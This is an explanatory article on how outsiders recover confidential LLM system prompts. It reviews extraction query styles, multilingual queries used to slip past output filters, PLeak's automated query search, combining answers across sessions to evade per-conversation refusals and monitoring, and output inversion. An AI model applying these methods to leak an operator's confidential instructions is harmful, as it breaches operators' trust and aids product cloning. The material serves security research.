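# Reconstructing hidden system prompts from model outputs gathered over many sessions

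## Hidden prompts, sessions and why small leaks add up

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages in an application built on a large language model, a program that generates likely continuations of text. Users normally don't see these instructions, which may give the assistant a name and a job, set the format of its answers, describe the tools it can call and list the requests it should decline. Many companies keep the prompt confidential. Any competitor can often rent the same underlying model, so anyone who has the prompt can more or less copy the product, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito argue in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023).

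Outsiders who try to recover such a prompt usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send messages and read replies but cannot inspect the model's weights or internal state. An extraction query is a message written to make the model disclose its system prompt. Sometimes a single query recovers the whole prompt. In other cases, the reply contains only a fragment, such as a quoted phrase, a paraphrase, or a pattern in the answers that hints at a rule. Every conversation normally uses the same prompt, so an outsider can use aggregation, which means combining fragments from many conversations into a fuller text than any one of them reveals.

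### What the hidden text contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes part of its own prompts. One example is the entry of 24 July 2026 in its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French-language page that gives the prompt itself in English. The prompt starts with product information, then covers refusals, legal and financial questions, tone, users in distress, political even-handedness and, near the end, how recent the model's knowledge is. The rules range from broad ones to instructions as narrow as avoiding the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

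*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) sorted the text of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols, 12% with formatting and style, and only 5% with safety policy. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words and those for coding agents 3,878. These figures are rough because most of the corpus consists of leaked or reconstructed documents of unknown accuracy, and the automatic classifier got only 35 of 48 passages right in a small check. Still, they suggest that anyone reconstructing such a prompt has to recover thousands of words, mostly operating instructions. Developers sometimes also leave material in prompts that doesn't belong there, such as the access keys to outside services reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang,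 Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a new session does not clear the prompt

The application builds one long input for the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. When the user sends a second message, the application submits the system prompt, the first message, the first reply and the new message together.

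The resubmission is necessary because the model by default keeps nothing between requests. It appears to the user to remember the conversation because every request includes the transcript. Anthropic describes its Messages API, which other companies' programs use to reach Claude, as stateless by default, with the developer sending the full conversation history each time. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request independent and stateless.

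A session is one conversation with its own history. A new session starts with an empty transcript, but the application still puts the system prompt at the front because the product needs it to behave as intended. Zhang and colleagues write this as f_p(q) = LM(p, q), where the service f passes a fixed secret prompt p and a query q to the language model. In their set-up, the service resets between queries, so only q changes.

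This asymmetry favours the outsider. Any caution that depends on the conversation so far disappears with it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes a rule from the prompt of Claude Fable 5.1 under which the model, having once declined to reproduce lyrics, keeps declining reworded requests "for the rest of that conversation". The rule concerns copyright, but its scope is typical. In a new session there is no earlier refusal for it to attach to. (Some applications do carry notes from past chats into new ones, which weakens the point for those products.)

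### Why the same question gets different answers

Two sessions that open with an identical message can still bring different replies, because the software picks words partly at random. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

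It then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The constant T is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible at the start of a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token scores 3 higher. At T = 1 the compliant token comes up about 4.7% of the time, or once in 21 sessions. At T = 0.5 it comes up about once in 400. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a different first token can lead to a full disclosure instead of a refusal. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do on the twentieth attempt, which is why Yang and colleagues sent each of their queries ten times. At temperatures near zero, repeating a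 message reveals very little new, so an outsider would have to vary the wording.

### Exact words, meaning, and how to score them

Verbatim recovery means getting the prompt's exact words, while semantic recovery means getting its meaning in other words. Which one matters depends on what the developer wanted to protect. A paraphrase is enough to clone a travel assistant, but an access key is useless unless every character is right.

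Researchers who know the true prompt can score a reconstruction against it. Nayan and colleagues use four measures that recur throughout this literature.

| Measure | How it works | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counts a success only if the reconstruction and the prompt are identical | The complete wording is out | Nothing about the text; but a low score can hide a copy with one wrong comma |
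| Substring match | Counts a success if the whole prompt appears as one unbroken run in the reconstruction, after tidying of details such as spacing | The complete wording is somewhere in the reconstruction | How much invented text surrounds it |
| ROUGE | Measures the overlap of words or word sequences | Much of the wording is there | Whether a changed word reverses a rule |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares the directions of the two lists | The texts deal with similar matter | Whether the particular rules, names and limits agree |

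The definition of "exact match" varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues count a guess as an exact match if it contains every sentence of the prompt, in any order and with any amount of other text around them. Nayan and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the guess must be identical to the prompt, so the two studies' exact-match rates should not be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues also use ROUGE-L recall, a variant of ROUGE that finds the longest series of tokens occurring in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the prompt. They treat the result as the share of the prompt's tokens that leaked, and count 90% or more as an approximate match. Recall ignores whatever else the guess contains, so adding invented text does not lower the score.

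A worse weakness of word overlap is that it can rank a reconstruction with the opposite meaning above a correct one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares an instruction to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them with a version that tells the agent to refuse all three. The reversed version scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a terse restatement that keeps the original meaning scores only 27. The reversed version also scores almost 97 on BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual words and is distinct from the whole-text cosine in the table.

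Cosine similarity handles paraphrase better. For embeddings a and b it is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which reaches 1 when the two point the same way. However, prompts for similar products can score high even when they share little wording, because they cover similar topics. Patsakis and colleagues compared prompts from different vendors and found that those of Devin and Amp, two coding agents, had a cosine of 0.915 while sharing almost none of their five-word sequences (an overlap of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1). Devin and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent reached 0.893 with an overlap of 0.001. A guess at what a coding agent's prompt probably contains might therefore score well without any leak, so a cosine of 0.9 is much more informative when compared with the score of a generic prompt for the same kind of product. The same caution applies to learned inversion. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting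 LLM Outputs* (2024) reports similarities above 92 out of 100 for prompts inferred from ordinary answers, although scores from different embedding models and different kinds of prompt are not strictly comparable.

All four measures compare texts, but one can also compare behaviour. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both to define the attacker's goal, which is to find the prompt most similar to the hidden one among those that make the model give sufficiently similar outputs on every test input. The behavioural requirement would catch the reversed calendar instruction if a test input is about the calendar, but it does not check rules that no test input triggers.

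### The aggregation problem

The same problem arose in database security long before language models. Known as the aggregation problem, it occurs when individually harmless answers reveal a secret when combined. An agency may give any caller one employee's phone extension, but the full directory would show how many people work in each department. Even if a payroll system returns only totals, a user can ask for a department's total pay, then for the total without its newest member, and subtract to find that person's pay. A control that checks each request separately will allow both.

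Hidden prompts fit this pattern, except that the database returns true records, while a language model can produce a plausible instruction that its prompt does not contain. Nayan and colleagues note that weak evidence can build up over several interactions, but also that a direct request may succeed in one turn, so aggregation is not always needed.

A hypothetical example illustrates how small leaks add up. If a prompt has 40 fragments and each session reveals each fragment independently with probability 0.05, an average session reveals two. A given fragment stays hidden through k sessions with probability 0.95^k, so the expected fraction of fragments recovered is 1 − 0.95^k, and the probability of having recovered all 40 is (1 − 0.95^k)^40.

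| Sessions | Expected coverage | Chance of having all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | about 1 in 50 million |
| 60 | 95% | about 15% |
| 100 | 99% | about 79% |

After sixty sessions, an outsider has nearly all of the hidden prompt, which is enough to make a copy that preserves its meaning. The outsider is still very unlikely to have the complete prompt, because recovering the last few fragments takes about as many sessions as recovering all the others.

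Fragments of real prompts will not leak this evenly. Some may never appear, perhaps because they govern a situation that no query brings about. If 8 of the 40 never appear, coverage cannot exceed 80%, however many sessions are collected. Unequal probabilities also slow the reconstruction. If half the fragments leak with probability 0.09 and half with probability 0.01, the average is still 0.05, but coverage after 100 sessions is about 82% instead of 99%, and the chance of having all 40 drops to roughly 1 in 9,000.

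Correlation can help or hinder reconstruction, depending on whether it is between fragments or between sessions. Suppose one session in twenty discloses the entire prompt and the other nineteen disclose nothing. Each fragment still has a 5% chance of appearing in a given session, and expected coverage is unchanged, but the outsider now has a 64% chance of obtaining the complete text within 20 sessions, without combining output from different sessions. Correlation between sessions reduces coverage. If the same query keeps producing the same opening paragraph, most sessions add nothing new. When 60 sessions provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, expected coverage is 40%.

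The example also relies on the number 40, which no outsider knows. After a run of sessions with nothing new, an outsider can't tell whether the collection is complete or has stalled at 80%.

### Four conditions for reconstruction

Without the convenient assumptions, reconstruction from many outputs seems to need four things. The outputs must contain some evidence of the prompt, and the outsider must be able to order or merge the pieces. There must also be some way to check the result, and the prompt must stay the same across the sessions that supply the pieces.

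How much of a prompt can be recovered depends partly on what the user can see. Li and colleagues tested an existing extraction method on prompts of five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of 4,000 or more. Recovery declined as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and declined again when a script removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer. An agent that shows its user only clicks on a screen reveals even less. Rules also differ in how often they affect the output. The Claude Opus 5 prompt includes an instruction to answer concisely, which affects nearly every reply. It also includes a paragraph on what to tell users whose request the system has rerouted from another model, which may not affect any of a thousand ordinary conversations.

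Fragments are easiest to merge when the end of one overlaps the beginning of the next. Structure also helps. The Opus 5 prompt, for example, wraps its sections in named tags, so a fragment that includes a tag can be matched to its section. Order often matters little for semantic recovery, except where one rule limits another. With paraphrases, an outsider can mistake two versions of one rule for two rules, and may end up with a reconstruction longer than the original.

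Reconstructed prompts are hard to check because the people who need the true prompt usually don't have it. Sometimes a developer confirms a reconstruction, or a vendor has published part of the text. Patsakis and colleagues compared five official Claude prompts with leaked counterparts, and in four of the pairs the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the official text's five-word sequences. But the official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, so the comparison left most of the leaked material unconfirmed. Without a reference text, people usually run a consistency check to see whether repeated or different queries produce matching answers. Zhang and colleagues reason that extractions that agree with one another are less likely to be inventions. Agreement doesn't prove that an extraction is accurate, however, because a model can also repeat the same invention.

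Reconstructing a prompt over many sessions depends on the prompt staying the same, and vendors often disrupt this unintentionally, partly by revising the text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company updates its prompts periodically. Willison, who tracks the changes, found that some revisions came without a new model version. The Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt, which dates from October 2025, changed in January 2026, and the Claude Opus 4 prompt changed twice. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed between dated releases of the official Claude Sonnet prompt, with replaced words counted as both. Each revision makes some unknown part of an outsider's collection obsolete.

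Prompt changes between sessions also make extractions harder to check. When Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, they compared it with a version an Anthropic employee had posted about a week earlier. The extracted prompt lacked three of the posted sentences and contained a new one. Extractions through several languages gave the same text, so the researchers thought it plausible that the extraction was right and that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. That caution seems right, because a method that always drops the same three sentences would produce similar results, though it would not so easily account for the new one.

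Several versions can also be live on the same day. Anthropic says that it publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which some chats use with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from the published text, it replied that the application adds extra blocks depending on which features are enabled in the session. Only the model's reply supports that detail, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement. A company might also deliberately run two versions at once to test different wordings on different groups of users. Combining fragments from both groups would then produce a prompt that no user ever had. Apparent contradictions in the result would not prove that versions had been mixed, because 286 of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined contain both language asking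 for brevity and language asking for thoroughness.

Finally, some of the prompt text varies by session or user. The published Opus 5 prompt has a placeholder for the current date and time, so sessions on different days receive slightly different text, and a strict exact match would fail on that line alone. The date is easy to recognise and sits in a fixed place. If an application also inserts a user's stored preferences, those are harder to spot because they read like any other instruction, and only a comparison between accounts would show that they belong to one person.

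## Combining the answers to many extraction queries

Reconstruction is easiest when one person sends many extraction queries to a model whose prompt stays fixed. Two experiments, from 2023 and 2024, showed that several answers are more useful than one in this setting. Their target models are several generations old, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest, but the methods for handling many imperfect answers are still worth understanding.

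### Prompts with known text

People had posted what they claimed were the hidden instructions of Bing Chat and of a GPT-3 bot that promoted remote work, but they rarely had the real text to compare with. For *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets*, Zhang and Ippolito (2023) therefore built small services around prompts they already had, attacked the services and scored the answers against those prompts. A later version of the paper, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, added Carlini as an author and used more models, prompts and queries.

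The early version took its prompts from two places. ShareGPT, a website where people post their ChatGPT conversations, supplied 200 opening messages for the test, and a public list called Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts supplied 153 role descriptions, such as a food critic or a Python interpreter. The final version added short task descriptions from Unnatural Instructions, a collection whose makers produced it with almost no human labour. It covered 11 models, all from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Alpaca-7B, five versions of Vicuna and three sizes of Llama-2-chat. (The number in a name like Alpaca-7B gives the model's size in billions of parameters.)

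The researchers wrote five queries by hand and used GPT-4 to generate 100 variations on them. They tried only 15 queries on GPT-4, but all 105 on the other models. Some queries simply ask the model to repeat the earlier text, exploiting its training to follow instructions. Others first try to cancel the developer's instructions. A third group supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, exploiting the model's tendency to continue the text it is given. The last kind imitates a conversation in which the assistant has already refused and the user has politely accepted the refusal before asking again.

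In the early version, which used only the five hand-written queries, at least one query recovered the prompt in most cases. The recovery rates on the ShareGPT prompts and the role descriptions were 80% and 98% for GPT-3.5, 77.5% and 86.2% for GPT-4, and 62.5% and 83.6% for Vicuna-13B. A recovery counted if it scored at least 0.6 on BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences. Both OpenAI models receive the system prompt separately from the user's message, but this did not keep the prompt hidden. GPT-4 revealed its prompt slightly less often than GPT-3.5 because it more often ignored the query and carried out the task in the prompt.

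### Picking the right answer out of the pile

The raw answers were often untidy. One from GPT-4 contained an entire prompt about counting anagrams, followed by two sentences from the extraction query, numbered as if they were part of the prompt. Another prompt instructed GPT-4 to read a text and name the speaker. GPT-4 replied that there was no text to read, and its reply contained 22% of the prompt's tokens.

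Comparing answers to different queries helps identify which text comes from the hidden prompt. The prompt stays the same across queries, while text echoed from a query changes with it and invented text often changes too.

Zhang and colleagues built this idea into a trained estimator. They started from DeBERTa, a language model that people typically use for judging text instead of writing it. Each training example consisted of the answers that several queries had drawn from one prompt, joined end to end in random order. DeBERTa had to predict how much of the true prompt overlapped with the first answer in the row. The researchers made 16,000 such examples from prompts they knew, and trained the model to minimise the squared error of its predictions. After training, it needs only the answers. For an answer e_i, the confidence score is

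P(e_i) = E_π[ f(e_i | π(e_j≠i)) ]

Here f is DeBERTa's prediction for e_i given the other answers in order π, and E_π is the average over orders. The order carries no information about the prompt but could affect the prediction, so the researchers averaged over eight random orders. The answer with the highest score becomes the guess, and a score above 90% counts as confirmation that it is right.

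Such a check can be judged by its precision, the share of confirmed answers that are right, and its recall, the share of right answers that it confirms. In the final version, precision exceeded 90% for every model except Alpaca-7B, where it was about 80%, and recall appears only as a plotted curve. In the early version, which used a stricter threshold of 95% and the BLEU test of success, precision was above 75% throughout, and recall was around 50% for Vicuna-13B and 70% for the two OpenAI models. If 60 out of 100 answers are right, a check with 90% precision and 70% recall confirms about 47 answers, 42 of them correctly, and misses the other 18 right answers.

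### Why the check matters as much as the guess

If each of five queries has an independent 30% chance of recovering a prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. But an outsider who cannot tell good answers from bad ones has to pick at random, and is still right only 30% of the time. The early success rates count a prompt as recovered if any query worked, which only someone with the true prompt can check. The estimator lets an outsider get most of the benefit of running several queries.

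A vendor's simplest reply to a leaked prompt is that the model made it up. Several matching answers to unrelated queries give good reason to reject that reply, where a single answer would give little, at least if the estimator's measured precision holds for that prompt.

It is less certain to carry over than the 90% figure suggests, because precision depends on how many of the incoming answers are right. In the example above, the estimator wrongly confirms about 12% of the 40 bad answers. On a well-defended application where only 10 answers in 100 were right, it would confirm 7 of those and between 10 and 11 of the 90 bad ones, so precision would fall to 40%. (This assumes that recall and the rate of false alarms stay the same, which they might not.) The services in the main experiment had no defences. Precision was lowest for Alpaca-7B, which also leaked fewer prompts than Vicuna-33B or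 Llama-2-chat-70B. This fits the reasoning above, although a weaker model might also produce answers that are harder to judge.

A guess scored as correct may still contain an important error. One prompt in the test asked the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The reconstruction dropped the words "or equal to" but contained 90.9% of the prompt's tokens, enough for an approximate match under the paper's 90% rule. A copy built from it would mislabel only 0.5 itself, which may not matter for a toy classifier but would for an eligibility rule.

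The researchers had no true prompts to check against for commercial products, so agreement between answers was their only evidence. They asked for the prompts in several languages, partly to get past output filters, and translated the answers back. Four answers from ChatGPT, in German, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese, agreed on the model family, the knowledge cutoff of January 2022 and the current date. Four answers from Google's Bard agreed less closely. The Spanish and French answers both include a rule about following the user's instructions thoughtfully, while the German and Dutch answers leave it out and list translation as an ability. All four describe Bard in similar terms, so an outsider could be fairly confident of the general description but much less confident of the list of rules.

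A good guess at the prompt can also help identify the model behind a service, which someone copying the product would need as well. Zhang and colleagues gave the guessed prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose outputs most resembled 20 outputs from the service. They chose correctly for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

### Randomness and length

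In the main runs, the services chose the highest-scoring token at each step, so the outputs varied only with the wording of the queries. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on three models at a temperature of 1. Each cell below gives the share of prompts recovered approximately, first without random sampling and then with it.

| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts |
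|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% → 53.8% | 72.4% → 61.2% | 77.8% → 75.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 97.8% → 92.4% | 85.4% → 73.6% | 97.4% → 96.1% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8% → 99.6% | 91.8% → 92.0% | 94.1% → 93.5% |

Randomness lowered the attacker's score by 11 or 12 points in two of the nine comparisons and by much less in the rest. A developer therefore gains little protection by raising the temperature.

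Length seemed to matter even less. Across the three sets of prompts and the 11 models, the correlation between a prompt's length and the share of it that leaked was −0.07, so length accounted for about 0.5% of the variation. This result supports a conclusion only about short prompts, because the early version of Zhang's experiment excluded ShareGPT conversations of more than 400 tokens. It therefore does not contradict the decline that Li and colleagues found in a test that included much longer commercial prompts.

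*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later models from the same vendor, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, were still "significantly vulnerable" to a new set of direct queries.

### Searching for a query instead of writing one

Hand-written queries depend on someone's guess about what will work. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan et al., 2024) replaces the guessing with an automated search. This search is difficult because an outsider can't tell from a refusal whether the query nearly worked or had almost no chance.

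PLeak gets around this with a rehearsal. The attacker runs an open model as a stand-in for the hidden one and collects a set of stand-in prompts, which play the part of the secret. For this pair, everything is visible, including the probability that the model assigns to each token. The attacker can therefore measure how likely a candidate query q is to make the model repeat its prompt, and look for a query that raises that likelihood across all the stand-in prompts at once. One can write the quantity to minimise as

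L_n(q) = − Σ_p Σ_t≤n log Pr(p_t | p, q, p_1 … p_t−1)

The outer sum runs over the stand-in prompts and the inner one over the first n tokens of each. The prompt p appears on both sides of the bar because it is both the instruction given to the model and the answer the model should produce. A lower L_n means the model is more likely to begin its reply with the first n tokens of its prompt.

A query consists of separate tokens, so the search cannot adjust it by tiny amounts. Instead, it uses the gradient, which estimates how the loss would respond to a small change, to choose which replacement tokens to try.

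The search starts with a small n, so that the query only has to extract the first few tokens, and then raises n in steps until it covers the whole prompt. Short targets are easier to reach. If the model reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets through five tokens 59% of the time but through 100 tokens only about once in 38,000 attempts. The first tokens also matter because they can determine whether the model refuses or discloses the prompt.

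The attacker only then sends the finished query to the real application, where it is not guaranteed to work. The attacker assumes that different models react similarly to the same odd input, and that a query that works for many stand-in prompts doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. The rehearsal requires full access to a model, but the method still counts as a black-box attack because that model is only a stand-in.

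Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on applications that they assembled offline and on 50 real ones on Poe, a platform that hosts assistants built on other companies' models. PLeak recovered prompts more successfully than either hand-written queries or optimised queries that the researchers adapted from attacks meant to make models break their safety rules. A search aimed at disclosing the prompt might be expected to beat methods designed for another purpose, so the hand-written queries are perhaps the more useful comparison for estimating what a casual attacker could do.

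### What the additional queries contributed

PLeak sends several queries to the same application and keeps the longest text that any two of the responses share. Hui and colleagues compared this procedure with a single query on the 50 Poe applications.

| Outcome on 50 Poe applications | One query | Several queries, keeping the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42% (21 applications) | 68% (34) |
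| Substring match | 60% (30) | 72% (36) |
| Whole prompt present, but with extra text (difference of the two rows above) | 18% (9) | 4% (2) |

The exact-match rate rose by 26 points and the substring rate by only 12. This difference shows that the overlap between answers helps remove text that does not belong to the prompt. The number of reconstructions that contained the entire prompt plus extra text fell from nine with one query to two with several. If no application got a worse result with several queries, at least seven of the 13 new exact matches came from prompts that the single query had already disclosed in full, so only the extra text had to be removed.

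The rest of the gain must come from making more attempts. Taking an overlap can only remove text, so the shared part of two responses contains the whole prompt only if both responses did. In the six additional applications with a complete prompt, the single query therefore fell short but at least two of the others succeeded. An attacker who sent the same queries and picked the best response with an estimator like that of Zhang and colleagues might have recovered those six as well, without taking any overlap. With 50 applications, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the split between cleaning and extra attempts is only approximate, but the overall improvement is large enough to take seriously.

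### Three imperfect responses

This example shows which parts of a prompt the overlap between responses keeps and which it loses. Suppose a travel service has this 18-word system prompt: "You are Marlow, a travel assistant. Recommend only partner hotels. Never mention refunds. Keep answers under 80 words." Three queries return these responses.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Of course, here it is. You are Marlow, a travel assistant. Recommend only partner hotels. Never mention refunds. |
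| B | You are Marlow, a travel assistant. Recommend only partner hotels. Never mention refunds. Where would you like to go? |
| C | As Marlow, I help with travel. Recommend only partner hotels. Never mention refunds. Keep answers under 80 words. |

Take shared text to mean an unbroken run of words. A and B share the first three sentences of the prompt, or 13 words. C has only the two middle sentences in common with each of the others, which is seven words. The longest of the three overlaps is the one between A and B, so it becomes the reconstruction. It leaves out the polite opening of A and the closing question of B, neither of which anyone could have recognised as stray text from one response alone. (The question in B might well have been an instruction to greet customers that way.)

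The 80-word limit is also lost. It appears only in C, and the procedure discards any text that occurs only once, such as the polite opening. Requiring all three responses to agree would have been worse, because it would have removed the first sentence as well and left only the seven words in the middle. Comparing pairs keeps text that any two responses share, so a query that failed completely cannot spoil the result.

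Small differences in wording can greatly shorten an overlap. If B had "Suggest" where the prompt has "Recommend", the run shared by A and B would break in the middle, and the best overlap would shrink from 13 words to the seven that A and C share. String comparison doesn't detect that the two sentences mean the same thing, so this kind of overlap works far better for verbatim recovery than for paraphrases.

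Agreement between responses can also preserve mistakes. If A and B had both opened with the same polite phrase, it would have become part of the reconstruction. Hui and colleagues' examples include one reconstruction that is missing a sentence and another that corrects a typo in the original prompt. A model that corrects a typo will probably do so in every response, in which case comparing responses cannot recover the developer's exact text.

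A person reading the three responses could recover more than the algorithm does. The end of C directly follows a sentence that also appears in A and B, so the reader could attach it there and obtain all 18 words. This would be full aggregation, because the result would contain more of the prompt than any single response. PLeak's overlap is never longer than the shorter of the two responses that produced it, and the estimator of Zhang and colleagues selects one existing answer without adding to it. Both experiments show that many queries make it easier to obtain a complete copy and to recognise it, but not that an attacker can assemble a prompt from pieces when no response contains the whole. The success rates for single queries suggest that attackers seldom needed to do so with the prompts and models of the time.

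### Separate sessions or repeated queries

Both experiments amount to repeated queries against a fixed prompt, and neither followed a product over weeks of ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues reset the service between queries and made each query the first message of its conversation. Hui and colleagues define a response as a function of the system prompt and the query, with no term for conversation history.

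For a model without memory, this is nearly the same as opening a new session each time, because the second query produces LM(p, q₂) in either case. Continuing the old conversation would instead produce LM(p, q₁, r₁, q₂), where the context includes the first query and its reply r₁. If r₁ disclosed part of the prompt, the attacker could then ask for the rest.

The equivalence applies to the model but not to the rest of the service. If the prompt changes between sessions or differs between accounts, PLeak's overlap will discard any sentence that only one session contained, even if it was genuine for one group of users. The operator may also keep logs that the model has no access to, where a hundred queries from one account within an hour would stand out even if each opened a new session. However, Nayan and colleagues caution that scoring queries one at a time is of limited use against an attacker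 who adapts over several turns.

Zhang and colleagues used a fixed list of queries, and acknowledge that an attacker who chose each query based on the previous answers could do better. Resetting the service erases the model's record of the exchange but does not prevent this, because the attacker still has every answer and can use a phrase from the first session to decide what to ask in the second.

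## Recovering a prompt from ordinary answers

PLeak and the estimator of Zhang and colleagues both need at least one response that contains the prompt's text. But a system prompt also shapes answers that never quote it. Suppose Marlow, the imaginary travel assistant, offers every customer the same three hotel chains and never writes more than 80 words. A customer who saw enough of its answers could work out two of its rules without asking about them. Prompt inversion automates this guesswork with a model trained to take a set of outputs and write the prompt that most likely produced them.

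Inversion gives an operator little to notice, because every question could come from a normal customer. (The designers of PromptKeeper, an output filter, tested it against inversion as well as direct requests.)

### Four harmless requests and 64 answers

Later studies usually compare their results with those of output2prompt, which three researchers at Cornell University described in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. To attack an assistant with a hidden system prompt, they sent it four harmless requests, which asked for short descriptions of the assistant, questions a user might ask it, situations where it would be useful and comparisons with ChatGPT. Each request asked for 16 items, so four conversations produced 64 outputs. These requests aren't typical of how people use a product, and a question about what an assistant is for draws much more directly on its prompt than an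 ordinary question, such as one about flights to Lisbon.

The inversion model is T5-base, a pretrained model with 222 million parameters and two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each output into a list of vectors, one per token, that represent its content. It processes the outputs separately and then joins the lists end to end:

h = Enc(y_1) ⊕ Enc(y_2) ⊕ … ⊕ Enc(y_n)

Here y_i is the i-th output, n is the number of outputs and ⊕ means joining. Processing the outputs separately saves a lot of memory. With 64 outputs of 64 tokens each, comparing every token with every other takes about 16.8 million operations, while comparing tokens only within their own output takes about 262,000. The loss in accuracy was small. Allowing comparisons across outputs raised BLEU from 56.8 to 60.6 on one set of prompts. Averaging the encodings instead of joining them gave a much higher training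 error, so the details of individual outputs seem to matter.

The decoder then writes the prompt, always picking the most likely next token given all the encodings and what it has already written. It can aggregate information across outputs, taking the assistant's name from one and its tone from another. Because it can also produce words that appear in none of the outputs, it can recover an instruction that no answer quotes, but it can also invent an instruction that the prompt never contained.

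Training requires many prompts whose text the attacker already knows. Since no large public set of system prompts existed, the researchers collected 26,000 names and descriptions of custom assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store and had GPT-3.5 write a prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained on 25,000 of these prompts, with 64 outputs per prompt (1.6 million in total), and kept 1,000 prompts for testing. Training took four hours on a single graphics card, and the attacker can finish it before contacting the target.

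### Results on user prompts

The researchers also tried output2prompt on user prompts, where the entire input is hidden and the attacker sees only repeated answers to it. They trained this version on 30,000 prompts and sampled 64 answers to each test prompt from Llama-2 Chat 7B. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 96.7 out of 100 and a BLEU of 56.8, and 21.1% were exact. An older method that uses the model's next-token probabilities scored lower on cosine similarity (93.5) and BLEU (53.4) but recovered more prompts exactly (26.6%).

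Recovering a prompt's meaning took very few answers, fewer than recovering its wording. Two answers were enough to beat the older method on cosine similarity, but beating it on BLEU took 32. Going from 64 answers to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point, to 57.7, and cosine similarity fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.5. Having more varied answers helped more than having more of them. Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 1, which made the answers more alike, reduced BLEU by about 12 points.

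An inverter trained on Llama-2's answers also worked on answers from GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, with cosine similarities between 92.4 and 93.4, but exact recovery fell to between 6% and 9%.

### Results on system prompts

For system prompts, the researchers trained the inverter on GPT-3.5's answers and tested it on three kinds of prompt. The last column gives the share of reconstructions that GPT-4o rated as likely to produce outputs similar to the true prompt's.

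| Test prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Judged similar in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts written by GPT-3.5 | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99.0% |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |
| Real prompts from the GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 65.5% |

Transfer between models looked even better for system prompts than for user prompts. On synthetic prompts, cosine similarity stayed above 97 when the answers came from GPT-4, Llama 3, Mixtral or Qwen1.5, although BLEU fell to 20.2 for GPT-4 and 12.6 for Qwen1.5.

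The synthetic results probably overstate how much the answers reveal about the prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote the training and test prompts from the same template, and each one elaborates on a name and description that anyone can read in the GPT Store. Someone who gave GPT-3.5 that public description and asked for a prompt might come close to the hidden text without collecting any answers. The score of 98.1 doesn't show how much of the inverter's accuracy came from the answers and how much came from prior training on prompts of this type.

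The real prompts are a better test, but there were only 29. GPT-4o approved 19 of the reconstructions, and 18 after the researchers trained the inverter further on 50 other real prompts.

### Inv2A and the model's own representations

T5 has to learn from examples how to map answers back to prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues argue in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (AAAI 2026) that the target model already contains much of this mapping. Their method, Inv2A, rests on two assumptions about the model's latent space, the vectors that represent text inside it. Source invariance assumes that different answers to the same prompt share a core meaning, so their representations should share it too. Cyclic invariance assumes that the representations that lead from a prompt to an answer should also lead back from the answer to the prompt.

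The researchers looked for cyclic invariance in GPT-2, using 2,000 prompts. Training that raised the probability the model assigned to the answers given the prompts also raised the probability it assigned to the prompts given the answers, although it wasn't trained in that direction. But feeding the raw answers back into the model recovered almost nothing of the prompts, with a BLEU score of 4.75.

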